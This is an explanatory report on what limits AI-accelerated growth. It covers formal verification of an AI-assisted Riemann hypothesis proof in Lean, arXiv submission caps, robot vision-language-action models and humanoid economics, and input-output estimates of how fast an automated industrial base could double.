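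The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four things they had to establish. The formal statement had to be the real Riemann hypothesis, which was easy to check because Mathlib already contained a version that experts had vetted. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof itself. Rubinstein ran separate checks on university computers and finished the same day (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Others at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines on November 25, and six proof checkers had accepted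 it by the following day, in a run of five hours.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots this immediately. A statement of the Hodge conjecture is harder to check because it needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers. About 290 results came with Lean code, but in around 38 of these the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was quick to check partly because people had already defined it.

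The checker can also be wrong. In July, a bug let a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, get past both Lean and an independent checker (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). Claude helped address this by writing a new kernel, under close human supervision, and a proof that the kernel is consistent if standard set theory is. The kernel was finished by mid-October and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers in Lean (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). AI workers in mathematics have therefore made checking easier, as well as benefiting from how easy it already was.

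Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but it still takes thirteen steps as given. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distill the proof's ideas. Other mathematicians can rely on the theorem in the meantime, but the delay matters if they want to use the proof's methods on other problems.

### Rationing at arXiv

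The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, had no such check. In October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. People screen the submissions, and the cap rationed their time but did not increase it.

Moderators judge roughly whether a paper belongs on arXiv, not whether every step in it is correct, and Lean can't be used to make that judgment. This is why a proof of 17 million lines could get its certificate within a day while ordinary papers were subject to a quota. Most papers on arXiv are also not pure mathematics, and their claims depend on data or experiments that nobody can verify with a proof checker.

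### Bottlenecks inside AI research

If AI workers can speed up AI research, they will produce better AI workers, which will speed it up further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when this loop would keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. Their main measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Because better algorithms make AI more capable of finding further improvements, the loop keeps accelerating if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

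Several shortages could prevent this. People may remain scarce if AI can do only some parts of research, for instance because it has poor judgment about which ideas to pursue. Data may also run short. The most serious limit may be chips, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of released models. If more ideas can do little to make up for too few experiments, a million more AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. An attempt to measure how well researchers can replace experiments was inconclusive, so no one yet knows how much chips will limit research.

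Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. By their estimate, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual effect at about 9%. They also see signs that the effect has been rising, so it could cross the threshold later. The calculation leaves out the money that better AI brings in, which pays for more chips and data.

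Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI eliminates the computing needed for the first. The total falls by half, then stops falling until someone improves the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where verifying a result takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where testing an idea takes many more.

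The speed-up could also stay limited to this kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI would improve ever faster at easily verified tasks, including much of mathematics and programming, while a shortage of data held back the other abilities that the wider economy needs. Gains on easily verified tasks might eventually improve those other abilities too.

### Cheap checks, cheap mistakes and physical goods

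Most of these cases suggest that bottlenecks ease fastest where a machine can easily check the result. Two plausible reasons are that AI workers can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time, and that people can accept the successes without reading them. Formal proofs have both advantages, unlike arXiv's screening of papers, which has neither.

Automated tests catch many coding errors, but no program can confirm that a change to a large commercial product is a good one. The company in He and colleagues' study still handed most of its code review to AI. It could take that risk because engineers can usually undo a bad change quickly. When mistakes are easy to undo, a firm can remove a checking bottleneck by checking less carefully.

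The evidence for this pattern is limited because it comes from a handful of cases. Fields where work is easy to check are also the ones where AI is strongest, partly because developers can train a model on any task a computer can score. It's therefore hard to tell whether easy checking removes bottlenecks directly or mostly produces better AI workers, who then remove them. The boundary also moves, as the new Lean kernel shows.

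For physical production, the pattern helps with only part of the problem. A proof is finished once the kernel accepts it, and anyone can copy it, but even if a transformer design passes every simulation, a factory still has to build each transformer out of steel and copper. Tests are also slower. If a laboratory can run 50 batteries at a time through a six-month endurance test, testing 1,000 new designs will take ten years, however quickly AI workers produce them. Mistakes are also more serious. No one can undo a bridge collapse, so owners and regulators will be slower to replace human inspectors than a software company was to replace reviewers.

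Some physical tasks can be checked quickly and cheaply. A camera can show within a second whether a robot has put a part in the right place, and a dropped part usually costs little. Improvement on these tasks could be fast, at least where the robots exist. Engineering drawings, production schedules and purchasing are mostly desk work and might change as quickly as software did, over months or a few years. How soon this leads to more factories depends on how much of the physical work machines can do.

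## Whether AI can take over physical work

Suppose a factory manager wants a robot to move metal parts from a bin to a tray. The robot has to find a part in its camera image (perception), decide which part to take first (planning), and move its arm and gripper accurately enough to lift it (motor control). Somebody has to build an arm that is strong, precise and affordable. The robot also has to keep working when the light changes or two parts stick together. AI has got much further with some of these problems than with others.

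### From an instruction to a movement

Engineers used to program every motion of an industrial arm in advance. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model instead. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, such a model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands that move the robot. Developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. People make most of these recordings by steering a robot remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation.

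*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a leading example, a system that the startup Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. One model breaks a job such as cleaning a kitchen into steps such as opening the fridge door. A second model draws a picture of how the scene should look when the step is finished. The main model then predicts a short burst of movement from the instruction, the picture, recent camera images and the robot's joint positions. The robot carries out part of that movement, and the cycle starts again with new images.

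Perception is still imperfect. A small model designed to locate objects in cluttered scenes averaged 74% on 34 perception tests, compared with 72% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6, according to Le Fil Robotique's *GroundingPI* (2026). Motor control can require little computing. The model in *TurboVLA* (2026) issues commands 32 times a second on one consumer graphics card and succeeded in 97.6% of 2,000 trials on a standard set of simulated tasks.

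Errors add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job only 60% of the time.

### Binder's case that robots follow from AI

Binder's forecast of rapid industrial growth starts from the claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects behave, and an AI that could do all such jobs would also have learned to control things in real time. It would need only a machine to control, and Binder argues that good enough machines have existed for decades. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Robots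 may not need very good hands, since amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid, cable-operated fingers that had no sense of touch.

This is a good argument about hardware, but the part about AI is close to true by definition. Steering a robot from a computer is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can do that one too. But steering robots could still be among the last remote jobs that AI learns. The transition length counts from when AI can do *most* remote work, and a country could reach that point with millions of AI engineers and hardly any AI that can reliably pick up a screwdriver with a robot.

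*World Action Planner* (2026) provides some evidence of such a gap. A general vision-language model planned a real robot's actions and scored 10 on each of two unfamiliar tasks. The scores rose to 70 and 60 when it could also consult a world model, which predicts what the cameras would show after a given movement. These are only two tasks, but they were about as simple as putting a can in its place. However, the researchers had adapted the world model to the scene with just ten failed attempts and no successful ones, so the improvement took little extra data.

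The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that seeing, walking and grasping come easily to people but can be harder for machines than mathematics or logic. Bara (2025) adds this pattern to Restrepo's model, in which AI can do any job given enough computing power, in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ computing operations, ten million times as many as an hour of cognitive work. In the paper's numerical example, AI takes over the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after 92.

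The 92 years come mostly from a unit error. The example starts with a world computing capacity of 10²² operations a year, which a single H100 chip could perform in about four months. Earlier in the paper, Bara gives 10²² as the capacity per second, which is realistic. Using the per-second figure reduces the 92 years to about six. However, the example covers only 500,000 workers. For 100 million physical workers, the formula gives 32 years if computing grows by 22% a year, as Bara assumes, and seven if it grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found.

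Computing power is probably not the obstacle. TurboVLA runs on one consumer graphics card, so it uses at least several hundred times fewer operations than Bara assumes, but it can't do a wide range of jobs.

### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60 to 80% of the time on tasks that are new to it or to the robot it controls.

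In one experiment, the researchers had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. They had recordings of a small, light robot folding laundry, but none of these arms doing so. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had steered robots for 375 hours on average but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6%. This result is impressive for the model, but it also weakens Binder's claim that hardware is no obstacle, because the same ten people could presumably have folded the shirts by hand without much trouble. Lack of practice must explain part of the difference between folding by hand and folding with the arms, but the arms are also hard to steer and their grippers are imprecise.

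Longer jobs are harder for robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when researchers asked the model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related examples in a public dataset. With so much training data, nobody can be certain which tasks are new to the model.

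Other laboratories report similar numbers. The model in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) succeeded in 92.5% of short, familiar tasks and scored 82.5% on longer ones with unfamiliar objects, where a half-finished job earned partial credit. It reached 72% on tasks that needed two arms. The researchers ran each task just ten times, so few that even ten successes are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports an average of 57.4% on a large set of simulated household tasks, almost 11 points better than the previous record.

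In a real workplace, several things often change at once, such as the lighting, the table and nearby objects. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) warns that a high score on familiar tasks is poor evidence that a robot can cope with such changes.

### The shortage of practice

Developers trained language models on text that people had already written, but no such archive exists for robot movements. Partly for this reason, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production could grow, expects machines to take over physical work later than cognitive work. Documents and meeting notes show how office work gets done, but somebody has to pay to collect data on physical tasks.

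More data helps. Xiaomi trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement and got its largest improvement on unfamiliar combinations of tasks. A thousand robots each recording 100 hours a week would produce that much in a week, so variety is a bigger problem than hours of recording. If the robots all folded the same shirts, their data would add little. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data before training, performance on new tasks fell much further than when they removed a random fifth.

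Developers can also use poor data. In a laundry test, Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of recordings, and then on all of them. When they labeled each recording with its speed and quality, performance kept improving as they added data, even though the average recording got worse. Without the labels, adding data could make performance worse.

Touch is another gap. π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions but no touch readings from the fingertips, and a video of a skilled mechanic doesn't show how hard they press. The model can still peel vegetables and fold boxes, so a lot of useful work is possible without touch. Touch may matter more for jobs such as plugging in a cable behind a panel, where the hand blocks the view.

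A large AI workforce could help with some of this. In one experiment with the air fryer, π0.7's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after a researcher spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions, BusinessGhana reported. Ai and colleagues also trained the planning model on records of such coaching, without anyone having to steer the robot to produce new recordings. The robot then did several new tasks about as well without a coach as with one. Coaching involves watching a camera feed and writing instructions, so AI workers could presumably do it for thousands of robots at once. But it works only if the robot already has the basic movements, and each attempt still occupies a real machine.

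The other steps also divide into work at a computer and work with machines:

| Step | What AI workers can speed up | What needs real machines |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labeling images, creating simulated scenes | Pictures from actual workplaces |
| Planning | Coaching, rewriting instructions | Trying the plan on a robot |
| Motor control | Control code, training in simulation | Recordings of slipping, bending and sticking objects |
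| Hardware | Designing arms and grippers | Building prototypes and wearing them out |
| Reliability | Analyzing failures, choosing what to record next | Long runs in many different places |

Simulation moves some work from the right-hand column to the left. Developers train a virtual copy of a robot in an environment with simulated physics. Learning from other sources, such as video, also reduces the need for robot time. Physical Intelligence found in December 2025 that larger models begin to pick up skills from videos of people. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), a model that had first learned from video and recorded actions needed only 20 demonstrations of each new task. These methods weaken the argument from scarce data, but developers still need to test on real machines, especially for reliability.

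### From a demonstration to a service

Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 can make toast if someone explains the steps, but Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the company, said, "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast.'" According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found in October 2026 that humanoid robots were still far from general-purpose, and that researchers blamed problems with data and reliability.

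*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes how a business can turn a general model into a useful machine. Engineers record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One robot maker spent four days on this process to get its robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. On a commercial site in Utah, a wheel loader running Physical Intelligence's software loads material into dump trucks with no operator in the cab. But Physical Intelligence also writes that construction, surgery and warehouse work would each take "an entire company" to automate. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion and had no revenue yet.

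Rare events are a large part of the difficulty. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, compares robots with self-driving cars, which handle normal traffic well but meet unusual situations fairly often over a lifetime of driving, as a humanoid robot will too. Sexton replies that a humanoid robot weighs far less than a car and moves slowly, so its mistakes will usually do less damage. This is convincing for a robot that stocks shelves, but less so for an excavator, a crane or a robot that handles molten metal, which a country would need to expand its industry. Binder has a different reply, which applies better to factories. They are laid out for human workers today, but companies could redesign them for machines. A robot in a fenced-off area, with parts that always arrive the same way up, will meet far fewer surprises than one in a kitchen.

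Proving that a robot is reliable also takes machine time. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company has to observe about 30,000 attempts without a failure. At two minutes per attempt, this takes one robot 1,000 hours, or a hundred robots ten hours. The company can shorten the test by adding robots, but not by adding AI workers. The first few thousand robots in real workplaces are therefore valuable for the evidence they provide about reliability as well as for the work they do, provided they work in enough different places to run into different problems.

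### What humanoid robots do, and whether they pay

There are still few general-purpose robots. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 followed in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counts for the first half vary a lot. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry committee's figure of over 40,000 from China alone.

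Most of these robots don't replace workers. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, over 60% went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, and another 19% served or guided customers. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together only about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode's source classes over 70% as "industrial and commercial", but that category could include robots that greet shoppers. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places.

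IDC (2026) forecasts that annual shipments of humanoid robots will pass 510,000 by 2030, which is still small next to any large country's workforce. But humanoids are only one kind of robot. Amazon alone was using more than 750,000 warehouse robots by 2025, most of which do a few fixed jobs.

American companies make very few humanoid robots. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, while the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, according to Fortune (2026).

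Humanoid robot prices are already low. Binder notes that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot took in nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids. That is at most about $31,000 per humanoid, and less if some revenue came from other products.

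The $30,000 price of the robot in Binder's example is therefore realistic. If the robot runs around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, it saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. But this assumes that it is always busy, never breaks, never fails at a task and needs no electricity or computing.

A more cautious calculation might go as follows. The robot is as fast as a person at a task that takes two minutes, so each success saves $1. Each failure takes up ten minutes of a person's time, or $5, and the task still has to be done. Upkeep, power and computing cost $5 an hour. These figures are illustrative, since good measurements of upkeep and failure costs for such robots are scarce. They give these payback times:

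| Robot's success rate | Running around the clock | Running 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's case (no failures or upkeep) | 6 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 99% | 8 weeks | 32 weeks |
| 95% | 11 weeks | 47 weeks |
| 90% | 26 weeks | 2 years |
| 80% | Never | Never |

If the robot were half as fast as a person, the payback time in the second row would rise from 8 weeks to 20. Most businesses would still be happy with that. Upkeep and idle time can delay the payback without preventing it, but a robot with a low success rate isn't worth buying at any price. With these numbers, it has to succeed at least 86% of the time to earn anything. π0.7 succeeds 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks, which is too low, but often more than 90% of the time on familiar ones, which is enough. This would explain why robots now enter workplaces one task at a time, after engineers have trained them for that task.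 It also suggests that demand could rise suddenly once general models get somewhat better at new tasks.

A robot can be less reliable and still be worth buying if its failures are quick to fix. If a person needs one minute instead of ten to put a dropped part back, a robot with an 80% success rate pays for itself in about 11 weeks of running around the clock.

### People guided by AI

While robots are scarce, AI could make human workers more productive. Forethought imagines workers wearing phones or other sensors so that AI can watch what they do, advise them as they work, and coordinate large projects. This needs no advance in robotics. Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold, but stresses that the estimate is uncertain. To reach it, Forethought multiplies three factors and rounds down: a doubling of worker productivity, a tripling from better-run firms, and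 a doubling of the number of people doing physical work.

The factor of two for workers comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Some of their advantage is knowledge, which AI could pass on through an earpiece, but some is strength, dexterity and years of practice. The factor of three reflects the gap between top firms and average ones. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice can't supply, and better staff, who are already part of the first factor. The last factor depends on former office workers taking physical jobs and doing them well.

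Multiplying the three together also assumes that the supply of machines and materials grows to match. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, with σ at 0.3, free desk work and no additional machines, a 12-fold increase in effective physical labor raises output by only 60%. If better management also gets three times as much out of every machine, output rises 4.7-fold. That would still be a very large gain, and it could come years before capable robots do.

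Having workers wear cameras could also speed up the development of robots. Millions of workers would record an enormous variety of skilled physical work, much of it in the cluttered places where robots now fail. If models keep getting better at learning from videos of people, and workers agree to make these recordings, they could provide much of the training data that robots lack.

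## How fast an automated industrial base could copy itself

Suppose robots learn to handle unfamiliar tasks and can do all the work in factories, mines and building sites, including maintenance and repair, which Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5*, considers especially difficult to automate. Factories could then build their own robot workers. A shortage of people would no longer limit production, but a shortage of machines still would, because building more steel mills, power plants and machine tools requires existing ones. How fast production could grow would then depend on how long this equipment takes to duplicate itself. Economists have had a way to calculate this since before the first electronic computers.

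### A recipe for every industry

The calculation starts from an input-output table, which shows how much each industry buys from every other industry in a given year and how much it sells to final users. Dividing each purchase by the total for the industry's column gives what the International Input-Output Association (IIOA) calls technical coefficients. For steel, these might show how many cents of ore, coal, electricity and freight go into each dollar of output.

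Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) turns the answers into tables. The latest tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

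The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the same period how fast an economy can expand if all its industries grow in step. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* gives a textbook treatment of this maximal expansion rate. With recipes taken from input-output tables, it is the growth rate g that satisfies

x = (A + δB + gB)x

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. A lists the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output. B lists the machines and buildings each industry must have in place per dollar of yearly output, and δ is the fraction of these that wears out each year. The right-hand side adds up the inputs used this year, the replacements for worn-out equipment and the new equipment for growth. Nothing is left for people to consume, so g is the maximum growth rate.

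An invented economy with only two industries shows how it works:

| Needed for $1 of yearly output | Machine industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machine parts used up | $0.20 | None |
| Energy used up | $0.20 | None |
| Machines in place | $0.50 | $2.50 |

If the machine industry produces $100 of machines a year and uses up $20 of parts and $20 of energy, the energy industry has to produce $20 of energy a year. Each industry needs $50 of machines in place, for a total stock of $100. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 go into parts and, if 10% of the stock wears out each year, another $10 replace old machines. The remaining $70 enlarge the stock by 70%, so the growth rate g is 0.7 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or 0.693 / 0.7, which is about 0.99 years.

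The energy industry sells only a fifth as much as the machine industry but holds half of all the machines. If it needed twice as many machines, g would fall to 0.43 and the doubling time would rise to 1.6 years. A single industry that needs a lot of equipment can therefore slow the whole economy's growth, even if its sales are small.

### About a year per doubling

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, does this calculation with 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 tables. Robots and data centers replace every worker, at $30,000 per robot body, and all other methods stay as they were in 2017. Binder then adds complications one at a time. Converted from growth rates into years per doubling, the results are:

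| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

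Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The last row uses a standard economic formula for how people weigh consuming now against consuming more later.

Binder's later article for general readers gives rounder figures. Output doubles roughly once a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included. The doubling time is 20 months if the economy reinvests half of what it produces, and closer to two years if it stops burning fossil fuels.

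These rates are far higher than any in the historical record because an automated industrial base could reinvest much more of its output. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense today because nobody would be available to staff them. If factories could also produce their staff, nearly everything they made could go into expansion.

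The results are more sensitive to the cost of AI labor than the article suggests. According to the article, even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. In the technical paper, with plants running around the clock, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18 if robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing. That is still very fast by historical standards, but it is a large difference if two countries are racing.

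A solar grid with four hours of battery storage gives a doubling time of about 18 months before construction delays, and nuclear power gives about 17. But a reader pointed out that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

### The first doubling takes longer

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if its industries are in the right proportions, and those of the United States are not. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction rises from 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. To grow that fast, today's economy would need to produce fewer restaurant meals and more machine tools, which are themselves made with machine tools.

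Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, models the changeover using a simpler table of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides where every new machine should go, while keeping people's consumption of each good at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since so little of either is produced now. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow most slowly because the industry is already large and takes a lot of equipment to expand. Binder uses them as a stand-in for the size of the whole economy:

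| Output of utilities | Plants run as they do now | Around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures leave out construction delays. If new equipment takes half a year to come into use, and people consume half of what the economy produces, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running around the clock, and the second takes another 2.3 years. This is close to the schedule in Binder's article, in which overall production takes several years to double, and electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two.

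An eventual doubling time of about a year is a poor guide to the early years. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years from the first day would be ten times as large after four years, but on Binder's schedule electricity production would only have doubled by then. In a contest that might be decided within five years, the initial build-out matters much more than the final growth rate.

A simpler calculation in the same paper assumes that investors build a separate, fully automated set of factories, which reinvests everything it makes, and keep adding money from the ordinary economy. If they put in 13% of GDP each year, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but the factories make up the difference with about seven more doublings, which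 take roughly a year each. Investing less would therefore delay the first doubling of total output by years, but probably not by decades, provided the automated factories can double every year.

Dismantling buildings and machines that people no longer need does not help much either. When Binder let the planner do this and reuse the parts, it saved a few months at most. Most of today's equipment makes things people still want, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making steel.

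Robots would not be the main constraint. Their number would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth, with plants running around the clock. In a bottom-up study that Binder cites, Epoch AI found that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

Binder starts counting only when machines can do all of the work, which is later than the point from which the transition length is measured. Any years that robots take to catch up therefore add to the four or five years for the first doubling. Some of the build-out might happen while robots are catching up, since companies would already be ordering robots and machine tools. Binder mentions this possibility but does not model it.

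### Two rougher estimates

Forethought's research note of May 2025 reaches similar doubling times with much simpler arithmetic. In one estimate, American manufacturers would need about two years to produce as much as their physical capital is worth, because in 2022 they added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. (Forethought's page gives both figures in billions, which cannot be right, because Binder's BEA data put all private productive capital at about $27 trillion.) Forethought then shortens the estimate to a year or less, mainly because AI could manage factories better.

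Dividing one number by the other leaves out compounding. If factories put new equipment to work as soon as they made it, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. Allowing for 10% of the equipment to wear out each year raises it to 1.8 years, fairly close to the original estimate. A more serious problem is that manufacturers own only about a fifth of private productive capital, and factories also depend on mines, power plants and railways, which would have to grow with them. Input-output tables make it possible to count these other assets.

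Forethought's other estimate of the doubling time is based on how quickly a robot pays for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost assumes existing factories, and a growing robot population needs new ones. If the price of a robot covers a factory that lasts ten years, and the number of robots has to double in one year, the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold. Building factories quickly also costs more. With these corrections, the doubling time rises to between one and two years, though free cognitive labor might bring it down to about one year.

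*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a similar payback time of under six months. It adds that robots could multiply faster than their own earnings allow, because such high returns would attract outside investment. This holds until robot factories reach full capacity, after which more investment mostly raises prices.

Payback time measures how much companies would want robots. Binder's robot pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy around it takes about a year to double, because robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in the fast-growing economy. The return would also shrink as robots multiplied, because competition among them would push down the wages used to calculate it.

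The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output and capital. Forethought also describes its note as rough, and gives the initial doubling time as about a year in one place and a few years in another. Past growth rates suggest the slower end of this range. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

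### Would growth speed up?

Forethought expects physical production to pass through three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories on their own, and eventually very small machines build things atom by atom. Growth could accelerate during the second stage because manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it. If each robot takes half as much work to make, the same factories can make robots twice as fast.

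Economists use a learning curve to relate a product's cost to how much of it the industry has made. Forethought collected estimates of how many times total production to date has to double before cost falls by half. Computer chips are an outlier at about 0.2 doublings, while the economy as a whole needs three and some energy and chemical technologies need ten. The only estimate for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which has not published its data. Forethought's own guess is between one and five.

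Suppose the number of robots doubles once a year at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years at a constant rate. If this pattern continued, the number would become infinite by the end of the sixth year, so the learning that shortens the doubling time must eventually slow down or stop.

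Forethought estimates that point from the supply of energy. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth and were as efficient as human bodies, there could be about 100 trillion of them. Going from 100,000 to 100 trillion takes 30 doublings. By then, the doubling time would have fallen to a few hours if it halves every three doublings, or to several days if it halves every five.

Such an extrapolation deserves little weight. The curves measure cost in money, and much of the historical fall in cost came from using less human labor, but labor would already be free in an automated economy. That economy's growth would depend on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment, and this amount has risen. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, calculated von Neumann growth rates from American tables going back to 1947 and found that the rate has fallen by more than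 half since then. Over those seventy years, companies replaced workers with expensive machinery. This raised output per worker, but a 2017 steel mill ties up more capital per ton than a 1947 mill did.

Construction delays would also offset part of any gain. In a one-industry version of Binder's model, g = a × e^(−gL), where a is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years. If a is 0.8 and L is half a year, output doubles every 14 months. Making all equipment twice as productive raises a to 1.6, but the doubling time falls only to 8.5 months, because each new machine still takes half a year to start producing. Further improvements would help less and less unless the delays shrank too.

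Forethought acknowledges that a slow learning curve for one type of equipment could hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points to evidence that they do. If so, that would weaken forecasts based on self-reinforcing research. This is a good reason to doubt steady acceleration, but not a yearly doubling, because Binder's basic calculation includes no research.

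Forethought's third stage is speculation. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, but this shows only that physics allows some complex things to copy themselves quickly. These animals can't make industrial goods, and nobody has built small machines that can both copy themselves and make everything an industrial economy needs.

### Offices, order books and foreign suppliers

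The 2017 tables describe an economy designed for human workers, so Binder's basic estimate of the doubling time is probably too long. Companies pay for office buildings, payroll departments and vehicles with driver's cabs, which an automated mine would not need. In Binder's *Part 3*, removing them shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to 9.5, with construction delays included. Automated factories could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because building a machine to last 30 years wastes steel when the economy doubles every year. They could return to older methods that need more labor and less equipment. With several such changes combined, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

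The saving on offices is easy to believe. The other savings are less certain, as Binder admits, because they depend on guesses about how flimsy a machine can be and still work, or on comparisons between products that have changed a lot since 1947. They would also take time to put into practice, so they matter more for the later doublings than for the first.

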